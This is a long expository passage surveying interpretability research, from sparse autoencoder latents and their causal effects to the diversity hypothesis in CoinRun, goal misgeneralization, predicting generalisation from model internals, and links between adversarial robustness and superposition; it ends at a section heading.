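As OpenAI's example of the full-stop neuron illustrated, a description of what activates a latent can leave its effect unclear.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured both what activates latents and what they do in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using 100 random latents from every layer. For each latent, they multiplied its decoder direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into scores for possible next tokens. The 20 tokens with the highest scores served as a guess at what the latent represents. A latent's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that appear among these 20. Its output score measures how far forcing the latent on promotes at least one of the 20. If $r$ is the rank of the best-placed of these tokens, $p$ its probability and $V$ the size of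 the vocabulary, the output score is the increase in:

$$\left(1 - \frac{r}{V}\right)p$$

Latents rarely had both a high input score and a high output score. A latent in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was almost zero. When the experimenters forced it on strongly, the model wrote "school" repeatedly, as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Forcing it on produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. Describing the first latent by its inputs would be accurate but would mislead anyone who expected it to make the model write "primary".

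In the first half of each network, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Latents in the middle scored low on both. Wang and colleagues trained all their SAEs on these middle layers, so the weak correlation they found may not apply to early or late layers. A latent can respond to something easy to describe and still have a low input score if the tokens that activate it differ from those its direction promotes, so *SAEs Are Good for Steering* doesn't show that interpretable latents have little effect on the output.

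Choosing latents with high output scores improved steering. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold gain on AxBench, but that is relative to the benchmark's published scores for SAEs. In their own runs, the best output-score cut-off raised the steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31, gains of about 86 and 21 per cent. Asking the model to include the concept scored about 1.07 at both layers, so even well-chosen latents were a relatively poor way to control the output.

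Paulo and colleagues compared two descriptions of individual latents in layer 32 of Gemma-2-9B, one of the text that activated a latent and one of how the model's writing changed when they forced it on. They scored the output description by how much more plausible it became to a language model after it read the altered text. Latents with worse input descriptions tended to have slightly better output descriptions. The interventions were of equal strength, so the comparison doesn't measure which latents have larger effects. It does suggest that some latents look uninterpretable only because researchers describe what activates them rather than what they change in the output.

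*From Input to Output* (2026) reports that in middle layers, neither the text that activates a latent nor the tokens its decoder direction points to reliably describe the latent's effect. Its scoring method therefore uses the output changes researchers observe when they intervene on the latent.

### One latent with many effects

Even a measured effect may not carry over from one text to another. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same latent in many contexts and recorded the change in the model's logits, the scores it gives every possible next token before converting them to probabilities. If $\hat{x}_c$ is the SAE's reconstruction in context $c$, the effect of removing latent $j$ is:

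$$\Delta_j(c) = \text{logits}(\hat{x}_c \text{ without } j) - \text{logits}(\hat{x}_c)$$

Both terms use the reconstruction. If the second had used the original activations, the difference would also have included the SAE's reconstruction error.

Removing a latent always shifts the activations along the same line, the latent's decoder direction. But later layers combine that shift with everything else in the context, so the effect on the logits can differ between contexts. To measure consistency, Hoang and colleagues averaged the cosine similarity between the effects in every pair of contexts. The average is 1 if removing the latent always lowers the logits of the same words in the same proportions. If removing it lowers only the logit of "apple" in one context and only that of "car" in another, the similarity for that pair is 0.

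The researchers studied two kinds of latent in three sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for the middle of Gemma-2-2B. One kind was active in tasks that depend on the prompt, such as copying an earlier word, applying an invented rule or translating a word. Only 3 of 239 cases had an effect with one consistent direction. The other kind helped the model recall which country a city is in. Only 25 of the 10,632 latents of this kind with enough data had an effect with a single direction, although they might be expected to behave more consistently. Between 14 and 36 per cent of them, depending on the SAE, had effects that varied mostly within a few directions. The exact counts depend on thresholds the researchers chose.

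Latents with inconsistent effects can still be important. In one task, the model had to give the label that the prompt assigned to certain words. Removing nine latents together cut accuracy from 100 to 18.4 per cent, while removing nine others with similar activity left it at 93.6 per cent on average.

A latent can have inconsistent effects and still be interpretable. For example, a latent that helps to copy earlier words has one easily described function, although it promotes a different word each time. Hoang and colleagues didn't score how well people could describe these latents. Their results suggest that a latent shouldn't be used as a fixed control for one output, and they help to explain why latents with good descriptions might have low steering scores.

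### Why activations cannot reveal effects

Suppose two units in a layer always have equal activations in ordinary text, but the model's output depends only on the second. The first unit's activation predicts the output perfectly, yet changing that unit alone has no effect. Since the two activations never differ in the data, no analysis of activations and outputs can show which unit the model uses.

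Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove a general version of this. If an intervention moves the activations in a direction that doesn't occur in the observed data, many networks could have produced the same data but would respond differently to the intervention. The data alone therefore can't determine the size of the effect or whether the intervention raises or lowers the output. The proof concerns scores that researchers use to find latents linked to a behaviour, such as correlations, rather than scores of human interpretability. But the same reasoning applies to scores of how well a description predicts activation, which use even less information because they ignore the model's output.

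The proof rules out a guarantee, but activations and effects could still go together in practice. Guo and colleagues therefore compared two ways of predicting effects in four language models. One fitted a line to the relationship between a latent's activation and the output. The other used the gradient, which measures how the output responds to a tiny change at each point in the layer. If $\Delta(h)$ is the planned change to the activations $h$, and $F$ is the output, the predicted average effect is:

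$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}[\Delta(h) \cdot \nabla F(h)]$$

When removing a latent changed the output, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91 to 97 per cent of cases, depending on the model, compared with 17 to 35 per cent for the fitted line. The line scored below 50 per cent partly because it used activations only at the last token. It therefore predicted no change for latents that were active only at earlier tokens, and the researchers counted those predictions as wrong. The gradient became unreliable for most latents when steering pushed the activations by five times a latent's highest observed activation.

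A latent that a discovery method ranks highly can have little effect on the model's output. In an example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the top-ranked latent barely changed this probability, while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. They picked this case after seeing their overall results, so it doesn't show how common such mismatches are. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise finds, across several tasks and steering methods, that the latents with the strongest statistical links to a behaviour are not the best set for steering it.

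### Latents that match a feature but never activate for it

Another way to interpret a latent is to compare its decoder direction with the direction of a known feature. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested this in a small artificial network that stored 22 features well in eight dimensions. A good SAE had a latent that closely matched each of the 22 features, but two of those latents never activated when their feature was present. Removing these two had no effect, even though their directions matched almost perfectly.

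The cause was superposition. In the earlier two-unit example, red is stored as (0, 1) and a curve as (0, −1). Suppose an SAE learns one latent for this axis, with direction (0, 1). Red activates it, but a curve gives a negative number, which the ReLU turns into zero, so removing the latent has no effect on curves. The usual measure of similarity ignores the sign and counts the latent as a match for both features. An experimenter can still promote curves by setting the latent to a negative value, which the SAE itself would never produce. In one such case, steering moved the intended feature's output 310 times as much as it moved the other features' outputs on average.

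A worse SAE had inactive matches for 3 of 18 features. Bal's abstract gives 77 per cent, but that figure comes from an earlier run and includes latents whose directions didn't match closely enough to pass the usual test. In a real model, GPT-2 small, only 7 of 83 concepts had a matching latent even under a looser standard, and one of the seven never activated. Seven matches are too few to estimate how common the problem is. Checking which inputs activate a latent would also expose the mistake, because the latent in the example would respond to red and never to curves.

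### What the latents leave out

All these tests concern only the part of a layer's activations that the latents capture. Researchers test how much a model's performance depends on the rest by replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction of them. This made the small model that Cunningham and colleagues tested much worse at predicting text. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations. With the SAE's reconstruction substituted, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth as much compute.

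More recent results often look better. Wang and colleagues report that their SAEs recovered nearly all of the loss, a measure that compares the reconstruction with setting the layer's activations to zero:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{zero} - L_{SAE}}{L_{zero} - L_{original}}$$

This measure can be near 100 per cent even when performance drops substantially, because zeroing a whole layer is so destructive. For example, if the original loss is 3.0, the loss with the reconstruction is 3.3 and the loss with zeros is 12, the SAE recovers (12 − 3.3) / (12 − 3), or about 97 per cent. But perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, rises from about 20 to 27.

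Many experiments avoid this drop by adding the reconstruction error back. Guo and colleagues did so, as did Hoang and colleagues when they removed groups of latents. Adding the error back isolates the effect of the latents, because nothing else in the layer changes, but the model is then still using information that no latent describes.

The latents that researchers have interpreted may cover even less. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that the interpreted latents explained only about a third of the variation in a layer's activations, and that the most selective of them did not have the largest effects. An explanation based on these latents could easily miss something important, although the other two thirds of the variation does not necessarily account for two thirds of the model's performance. A direction that varies very little could decide between "yes" and "no", while one that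 varies a lot might barely affect the answer.

The part of a layer that an SAE fails to capture also complicates comparisons between SAEs. Wang and colleagues trained 90 SAEs and found that sparser ones tended to have more interpretable latents but to preserve less of the model's performance. An SAE could therefore score well on interpretability by capturing only the parts of a layer that are easy to describe. A fair test of whether interpretable latents affect the model's output more would compare SAEs that preserve equal amounts of its performance.

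## Do interpretable features show that a model will generalise?

A model generalises if it does well on inputs that were not in its training data. We might expect such a model to have interpretable features, because handling new inputs requires features that match regularities in the world, and people already have names for many of those regularities. A network that only has to handle a fixed set of examples can instead memorise details that mean nothing to people.

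### The diversity hypothesis

In 2020, a group of interpretability researchers turned this reasoning into a hypothesis while studying CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges saws, enemies and pits to reach a coin at the right-hand end of each randomly generated level. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a convolutional network to play, adjusting the network to earn more reward, which it received for collecting the coin. For each image of the game, the network outputs a choice of action and a value estimate, which is roughly the chance of completing the level.

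"Understanding RL Vision" proposes the diversity hypothesis, which says that interpretable features tend to form at a given level of abstraction if, and only if, the training data vary enough at that level. When the data vary little, a network can succeed by memorising and gains nothing from general features, but when they vary a lot it needs general features, which tend to be interpretable. The paper expects exceptions to the "if" half, because a feature also has to be useful for the task.

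CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects, but it reuses a handful of visual patterns and follows a few simple rules. In the third of the network's five convolutional layers, the researchers found features for objects such as saws, coins and enemies. Earlier features seemed to be memorised arrangements of colour, and later ones were obscure mixtures of objects. This pattern fits the hypothesis, but it also suggested the hypothesis, so it is not a test. The researchers generated synthetic images to show what features respond to, and varying the game's graphics did not make these images clearer. They concluded that diversity may have to be judged against what the task requires, which makes the hypothesis harder to refute.

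The object features did affect play. When the researchers edited the network's weights to remove the saw feature, the share of levels that the agent lost to saws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 per cent, while the rates of other failures hardly changed. Making the saws invisible raised the share to 32.20 per cent, so the edited network still had other ways of detecting saws.

### Training on fewer levels

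To test the hypothesis, the researchers trained agents on fixed sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, with two agents for each size of set. Two of the researchers then rated eight features from each agent. These are the averages:

| Training levels | Success on training levels | Success on new levels | Features rated interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.0% | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 99.8% | 67% | 13% |
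| 1,000 | 99.7% | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 99.6% | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 99.4% | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99.5% | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99.5% | 99% | 84% |

Agents trained on fewer levels tended to do slightly better on those levels and much worse on new ones, as one would expect if they had memorised the training levels. Across the seven training-set sizes, the Spearman correlation between success on training levels and success on new levels is −0.89. Interpretability correlates about as strongly with success on new levels, at 0.86.

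Interpretability and success on new levels still do not always rise at the same rate. Between 100 and 1,000 training levels, success on new levels rose by 11 percentage points with no rise in interpretability. Between 3,000 and 30,000, success rose by only 9 points while interpretability rose by 50. One agent completed 90 per cent of new levels even though only about a third of its features were rated interpretable. The two measures agree better if we count failures instead of successes, since failures fell by about 30 per cent between 100 and 1,000 training levels and by 88 per cent between 3,000 and 30,000.

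The ratings are not very reliable, as the two researchers differed by 17 percentage points on average across all 14 agents. For one of the agents trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5 per cent of the features interpretable and the other 8.75 per cent. Without the 52.5 per cent rating, the average for 100 levels would be 9 per cent instead of 20, and the dip at the start of the curve would disappear.

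The researchers admit other flaws. The raters didn't know how many levels each agent had trained on, but they could sometimes guess, because an agent that has memorised its levels produces an unusually smooth graph of value estimates. They also stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. The researchers describe the results as illustrative and the hypothesis as "highly unproven".

The ratings also partly measured what they were supposed to predict. A feature scored well if it focused consistently on the same objects and its effect on the value estimate made sense, so a feature for background scenery scored lower even if it was easy to describe. An agent that relies on scenery is also likely to fail on new levels. Success on new levels rose with every increase in the number of training levels, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of generalisation from that of varied data.

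### A coin detector in an agent that ignores coins

In ordinary CoinRun, the coin is always at the end of the level, next to a wall. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ran to the end of the level and ignored the coin.

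Some of the same researchers tested the published agent from the 2020 work, and it behaved the same way. This agent failed only about one in 200 ordinary levels, and it had a readable coin feature that raised its value estimate. Anyone who took that feature as evidence that the agent would pursue coins would have been wrong. The comparison is imperfect because the altered levels came from a slightly different version of the game and differed in more than the coin's position.

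Langosco and colleagues also examined their own agent's value estimates on 950 images. The estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, but the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The value estimate was also a poor predictor of the agent's actions. It peaked just before the end wall, yet when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent went straight through it in all 114 cases. A readable account of what raises the value estimate may therefore not explain the agent's choices.

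Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. With these few misplaced coins, the agents learned to distinguish the coin from the end of the level, which they had not done with thousands of different layouts alone. This supports the idea that training levels have to vary in the right way. The result also limits what a readable feature can show, since the coin feature had formed in the original training, where the coin's position relative to the end never varied.

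*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) further supports the first half of the hypothesis, that variety favours the right features. On synthetic data, more varied training environments raised accuracy at selecting the relevant features from 0.20 to 1.00, while ten times as many examples raised it from 0.70 to 1.00. The gains are hard to compare because the starting points differ. Neither this experiment nor the one with moved coins rated features for interpretability, so neither tests the second half of the hypothesis.

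In another case study, missing features did indicate poor generalisation. Networks trained to predict the reward in CoinRun had low error on test data but badly mispredicted the reward on unfamiliar inputs. Interpretability tools showed that the networks did not adequately represent the relevant features, but the tools did not clearly show what the networks were computing instead.

### Memorised examples and grokking

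A model that memorises its training data can still have readable features. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained toy models of superposition on limited datasets of different sizes. Models trained on small datasets stored individual training examples in superposition, while those trained on large datasets stored features that apply to many examples. At sizes in between, error on new data rose before falling again, a pattern called double descent.

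A direction that represents a single training example is interpretable, because it is easy to describe once someone knows to look for it, but it is useless for new inputs. Adam Jermyn extended the experiment to datasets with repeated examples and found that a model can contain both single-example features and general ones, so finding general features does not rule out memorisation.

Grokking is the clearest case in which interpretable structure forms as a network starts to generalise. In grokking, a small network first memorises its training examples and much later, often abruptly, begins to get new ones right. Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out what happens in a small transformer that learns to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113.

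The network's method resembles reading a clock. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is a turn of 30 degrees, so adding 9 and 5 means turning 270 and then 150 degrees. The total is 420 degrees, one full circle plus 60, and the hand points to 2. The network likewise represents numbers as angles. For inputs $a$ and $b$, it scores each possible answer $c$ by adding up terms of the form:

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a + b - c)\right)$$

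for a few whole numbers $k$. Every term reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the method works for every pair of numbers, which explains why the network succeeds on pairs it has never seen. The method also formed gradually, before accuracy on new pairs jumped and while the memorised answers were still in place, so someone who knew what to look for could have predicted the jump. But arithmetic is a favourable case, since people already know algorithms for it, and few tasks that matter in practice can be written as a single trigonometric formula.

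### Predicting which rule a model has learned

A more general test is to read a model's internals on familiar data and predict what it will do on unfamiliar data. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, did this with 270 small transformers that classified strings of brackets as true or false. The training data fitted two rules equally well. If $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ are the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first $j$ of $n$ symbols, the counting rule requires:

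$$o(n) = c(n)$$

The nesting rule also requires that no closing bracket comes too early:

$$o(j) \geq c(j) \quad \text{for every } j$$

The string "(())" satisfies both the counting rule and the nesting rule, and "()))" satisfies neither, so a model's answers on strings like these can't show which rule it has learned. Its answer on "())(" can, because that string has two brackets of each kind but its third symbol closes a bracket that was never opened. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, and all 270 models reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on such data. The unfamiliar test used only strings that satisfied the counting rule and broke the nesting rule.

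On unfamiliar strings, some models followed the counting rule perfectly and others came close to following the nesting rule, often settling on it long after they had mastered the training data. Eighteen single-layer models instead judged unfamiliar strings by their first symbol. They did not use this shortcut on familiar strings, where it would have failed.

To predict the rule, Li and colleagues examined attention heads, which give each earlier position in the string a weight. They looked for heads whose weights at the end of the string separated positions that break the nesting condition from those that don't. In "()))", for example, such a head might give high weights to the last two brackets and low weights to the first two. They counted a head if it did this on at least 80 per cent of relevant familiar strings.

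Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with a qualifying head classified most of the unfamiliar strings by the nesting rule. The absence of such a head was less informative, since 32 per cent of the models that did so had none.

A useful forecast should also beat what we could guess from how a model was built. Li and colleagues compared three predictors on models held out for testing. The scores below give the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above one of the others, so guessing earns 0.5:

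| Predictor | Models held out at random | Whole training settings held out |
|---|---|---|
| Depth, number of heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Qualifying head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |

Depth and weight decay (a training penalty on large weights) alone were the best predictor when the held-out models shared these settings with the models used for fitting, partly because one-layer models never learned nesting. The internals still added information within known settings. Among models with the same settings that followed different rules, those with a qualifying head tended to be closer to the nesting rule. But the internals outscored the settings only for combinations of depth and weight decay absent from the fitting data, where the settings were little better than guessing.

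The last row of the table shows the result for a classifier that used 15 numbers, such as how concentrated each model's attention was and how much of it fell near the end of the string. None of these numbers refers to nesting, yet the classifier predicted generalisation slightly better than the heads that people could recognise as tracking nesting. Models' internals contain information about generalisation, but in this experiment the interpretable heads had no advantage except that they gave people a reason to expect nesting.

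The second task was closer to ordinary language. Li and colleagues examined 79 models that turned statements into questions, such as "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". A model that moves the main clause's auxiliary verb writes "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?". A model that moves the first auxiliary writes "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?". In the training data, the first auxiliary was always the main clause's, so both rules gave the same answer.

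Of the 79 models, 59 had a head that attended to the main auxiliary, and 76 per cent of those 59 favoured the rule based on sentence structure. That is only somewhat higher than the rate across all 79 models, which the reported figures imply was 67 per cent, or about 53 models. The difference from the 20 models without such a head is larger, as only about 8 of them favoured that rule.

### Heads that work against the rule they predict

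Li and colleagues next tested whether the bracket models used these heads. They spread every head's attention evenly over the earlier positions, which removed any tracking of nesting but left the rest of the model intact. The effect depended on the type of head a model had. Violation-detecting heads always attend more to the positions that break the condition. Models with these heads followed the nesting rule less after the change, as expected if the heads helped to apply it.

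Sign-matching heads favour the positions that break the condition when the string's last position also breaks it, and favour the other positions when it doesn't. Models with these heads followed the nesting rule more after the change, so the heads had been suppressing nesting even though their presence predicted it. Removing one head at a time gave the same pattern with smaller effects.

This finding depends on how Li and colleagues classified the heads. For this test they used each head's behaviour on unfamiliar strings, and a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings behaved differently on unfamiliar ones. When they classified heads by familiar strings, the only ones a forecaster would have, removing the tracking tended to reduce nesting for both types. Heads that suppress the rule therefore exist and correlate with it, but they are not simply the same heads used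 for the original forecast. In the question task, ablating the predictive heads changed behaviour by less than one percentage point on average.

The experiment also shows that an ablation that does no harm on familiar data is poor evidence that a component will not matter elsewhere. Spreading the attention evenly lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 per cent on average, but it had large effects on unfamiliar ones. The two effects were weakly correlated, at 0.24.

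### Predicting which answers are right

Li and colleagues predicted how whole models would behave. Someone who uses a single model may want to know which of its answers to trust. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested this mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks. The model had to say:

- which of two names in a sentence was not repeated
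- whether a price fell within a range
- which country a city is in
- which answer to a multiple-choice exam question is right
- which book a passage comes from, under an instruction not to reveal anything about Harry Potter (a correct response obeyed the instruction)

They then changed details that should not affect the answer, such as the currency symbol, the language of the names or the wording of the prompt. These changes made the model less accurate. Replacing English names with Chinese ones, for example, lowered accuracy on the first task from 98 to 83 per cent.

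The experimenters' main method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model has computed the intermediate result that it normally relies on. For example, earlier research had found that models complete the sentence "Alice and Bob were working at the shop. Bob decided to give a book to" by recording whether the unrepeated name came first or second. Here that name is Alice, which came first. The experimenters copy the activations that hold this record into a run of the model on another sentence, about Carol and Dan. If the record is intact, the model should now answer "Carol", whichever name was correct before. They repeat this with many sentences, and the score is the share of answers that are as expected. If 18 of 20 are, the score is 0.9, and the original answer is probably right.

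They compared this with the model's own confidence (the probability it gave to the words of its answer) and with probes trained on activations to tell right answers from wrong ones. Half of the test answers were right and half wrong. These are averages over the five tasks and over ten changes to them, where guessing again scores 0.5:

| Predictor | Familiar prompts | Changed prompts |
|---|---|---|
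| Model's confidence | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Probe on details irrelevant to the answer | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Probe on the last token of the prompt | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Probe on features that cause the answer | 0.90 | 0.78 |

The two bottom rows are the fairest comparison, because they use the same kind of classifier on different activations. The two probes score almost the same on familiar prompts, but the probe on causal features scores higher when the prompts change. In two of the tasks, the causal features are at the last token, so the probes hardly differ. In the other three, the average score on changed prompts is 0.81 for the probe on causal features and 0.70 for the probe on the last token.

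Counterfactual simulation scored best on eight of the ten changes. In one test, Huang and colleagues put two examples from Suriname before the question about which country a city is in, which cut the model's accuracy from 90 to 72 per cent. Counterfactual simulation then scored 0.93, while the model's confidence scored 0.69.

These results are better evidence for the value of reading a model's internals than for interpretability as a sign of quality. The comparison is between causal and non-causal features, and many of the non-causal ones were just as easy to describe. The researchers also needed to know the mechanism beforehand. On the exam questions, where they knew only how the model handles a multiple-choice format, causal features had little or no advantage over confidence.

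There is still little evidence on harder reasoning. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition based on olympiad mathematics. Entrants receive a problem that a model has solved and must predict whether the model would still succeed if the details of the problem changed. In early trials with an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, a probe on the last token of the problem was right 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Predictions based on signals of uncertainty during the model's reasoning were right 69 per cent of the time. The probe used no knowledge of how the model solves such problems, and Huang and colleagues found that kind of probe unreliable on changed prompts.

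### Why a feature can forecast what it does not cause

A feature and a behaviour can have a common cause. Li and colleagues give an example from genetics, where studies link red hair to a different response to painkillers. Hair colour helps predict the response, but dyeing someone's hair won't change how they respond. Similarly, training a network may produce both a rule and a by-product of learning it.

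Suppose 50 of 100 models learn the nesting rule, and a certain head appears in 40 of those 50 and in 5 of the others. Finding the head in a model then raises the chance that the model learned the rule from 50 to 89 per cent (40 of 45). This is true even if removing the head from every model would change nothing. The head could also make models worse at following the rule. If models that learned the rule follow it on 80 per cent of strings with the head and 90 per cent without it, they still follow it far more often than models that never learned it.

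A feature can help cause a model's answers without being a good predictor of whether they are correct. Huang and colleagues found activations in early layers that strongly affected the answer but predicted correctness poorly. They suggest that the model computes these activations easily whether or not it then answers correctly. If a model always reads a price correctly but sometimes compares it wrongly with the range, its record of the price affects every answer but can't be used to tell right answers from wrong ones.

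A by-product of training reliably predicts a model's behaviour only while training continues to produce the two together. For the bracket models, the score of the qualifying head fell from 0.85 to 0.73 when the models came from unfamiliar training settings. A feature that helps produce the answer should be more likely to remain informative, but it can also fail if the model switches to a different mechanism on unfamiliar inputs, as the models that judged strings by their first symbol did.

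## Are models that resist adversarial inputs more interpretable?

Unlike the unfamiliar inputs discussed so far, adversarial examples are built to make one particular model fail. An attacker takes an input that the model handles correctly, such as a photograph of a truck, and changes it so slightly that a person sees no difference but the model answers "car". To find the change, the attacker usually follows the gradient, which shows how each pixel affects the model's error. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step, while projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small ones. Both keep the change within a limit, $\varepsilon$. When $\varepsilon$ is 8/255, each colour value in a pixel can move by at most 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

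The standard defence is adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked inputs:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L_\theta(x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

The inner part finds the change $\delta$ that raises the loss $L$ most for an input $x$ with the correct label $y$. The outer part adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower that worst-case loss. Training this way makes networks much more resistant to adversarial inputs, but usually makes them somewhat less accurate on ordinary inputs.

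### Clearer pictures from robust networks

Adversarial training also seemed to make networks easier to understand. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) compared the last layer before classification in ordinary and adversarially trained ResNet-50s. In the ordinary network, they could give a photograph almost the same activations as a photograph of something completely different while barely changing how it looked. In the robust network, they had to change the photograph a lot to match the activations, and it came to resemble the other one. This worked even for classes missing from the training data.

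The experimenters also generated images to activate single units strongly. For the ordinary network, the images looked meaningless, and adding further constraints helped only a little. For the robust network, the images showed recognisable things. For a given unit, different starting points led to the same things, which matched the real photographs that activated the unit most.

Engstrom and colleagues suggest that this happens because people ignore tiny changes to pixels. A network that has to ignore them too will tend to rely on the things people rely on.

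Ilyas and colleagues gave a related account in the same year, which *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) summarises. In this account, non-robust features are patterns in images that help to predict the right label but don't survive small changes. A snout is a robust sign of a dog, while a faint texture that is more common in photographs of dogs might be a non-robust one. In an experiment supporting this view, researchers altered images until a network gave a particular wrong answer, relabelled them with that answer and trained a new network on them. The new network classified ordinary images correctly, so the alterations must have contained information useful for recognising the wrong class.

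On this account, an ordinary network is partly uninterpretable because it uses real regularities that people can't see. Adversarial training makes the network stop using them, which would explain both the clearer features and the lost accuracy. Interpretability would then correlate positively with robustness but negatively with accuracy on ordinary images.

The generated pictures are weaker evidence of interpretability than they seem, though. The procedure that makes them follows the network's gradient, and a robust network hardly responds to changes people can't see, so the procedure has to make visible ones. That could produce clearer pictures even if people were no better at predicting which photographs activate a unit. The 2023 comparison of nine image models shows that the kind of image can matter, since people did worse on more accurate models only when they saw synthetic images.

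### Training for stable explanations

If robustness makes networks more interpretable, interpretability might also make them more robust. Boopathy, Liu and colleagues tested this in *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification* (2020) using class activation maps, which show how much each part of an image contributes to the score for a class. The contributions add up to the score, apart from a scaling factor.

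Suppose a network gives a photograph of a monkey a score of 8 for "monkey" and 2 for "fish". For an attack to make it answer "fish", the two scores have to move by at least 6 between them. Each map adds up to its score, so the two maps must also change by at least 6 in total. If $I(x,c)$ is the map for class $c$, $f_c(x)$ is the score, $y$ is the true class, $y'$ is the attacker's class and $x'$ is the altered image, then a successful attack requires:

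$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\|I(x,y)-I(x',y)\|_1+\|I(x,y')-I(x',y')\|_1\Big) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\big(f_y(x)-f_{y'}(x)\big)$$

Boopathy and colleagues therefore added a penalty on the largest change that a small perturbation could make to the maps. One version searched for the perturbation that changed the maps most, and the other used the perturbation that raised the classification loss most. These are the percentages of CIFAR-10 images that a wide ResNet classified correctly under PGD attacks with different budgets:

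| Training | No attack | 2/255 | 8/255 | 10/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.5 | 25.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Adversarial | 72.0 | 60.5 | 17.0 | 8.5 |
| Stable maps, first version | 73.5 | 63.0 | 27.0 | 21.0 |
| Stable maps, second version | 69.0 | 59.5 | 29.0 | 22.0 |

The figures appear to come from 200 test images each, so differences of a few points mean little, but the advantage at 8/255 and 10/255 is larger. On a simplified version of ImageNet, the method was less accurate than adversarial training when there was no attack, at about 66 per cent compared with 79 per cent.

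This is doubtful evidence that interpretability helps. Because the maps add up to the scores, keeping the maps stable keeps the scores stable, which is close to what adversarial training does. Both versions also search for harmful perturbations during training. When the penalty covered only the map for the true class, accuracy at 8/255 was 6.5 per cent, no better than with ordinary training. A map can also be stable without being informative, for example if it highlights the same corner of every image. Boopathy and colleagues show some generated images that look as clear as those from adversarially trained networks, but they didn't test whether people understood the maps or the units better.

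### How superposition could make a network vulnerable

Superposition makes units polysemantic and might also make a network easy to attack, so it is a possible common cause of both problems. Elhage and colleagues suggested this in 2022, and Gorton and Lewis developed the argument in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025).

If a layer stores feature $i$ along direction $v_i$ with strength $a_i$, and the directions have length 1, then reading feature $j$ from the activations $h$ gives:

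$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \,(v_i \cdot v_j)$$

Sparsity keeps this sum, the interference, small on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can choose a combination of features that ordinary inputs never contain.

In the earlier two-unit example, the layer stores a snout as (1, 0), red as (0, 1) and a curve as (0, −1). Suppose a classifier uses this layer to identify which of the three is strongest, and a picture has 0.5 of red, 0.4 of snout and no curve. The layer holds (0.4, 0.5), so the classifier correctly outputs "red". An attacker then adds 0.04 of snout and 0.04 of curve, and removes 0.04 of red. Red is still the strongest in the picture, at 0.46 to the snout's 0.44. But the curve cancels some of the red, so the layer holds (0.44, 0.42) and the classifier outputs "snout". If the layer had a third unit for the curve, the classifier would still have output "red" after the same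 change.

With more features, an attacker can make even smaller changes to each. Suppose 100 features each have a dot product of 0.2 with a target feature. When one of them is fully active, it adds 0.2 to the target's reading, which the network can cancel with a negative bias. If the attacker raises all 100 by 0.05, each adds 0.01, but together they add 1, as much as if the target were fully present. The attacker can repeat this in the next layer, where the false activations become inputs.

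Gorton and Lewis argue that this explains why adversarial changes look like noise. On their account, the changes affect many features that share only their overlap with the target. It would also explain why robust networks look more interpretable, since with less superposition, more of their units can be monosemantic.

### Experiments that control superposition

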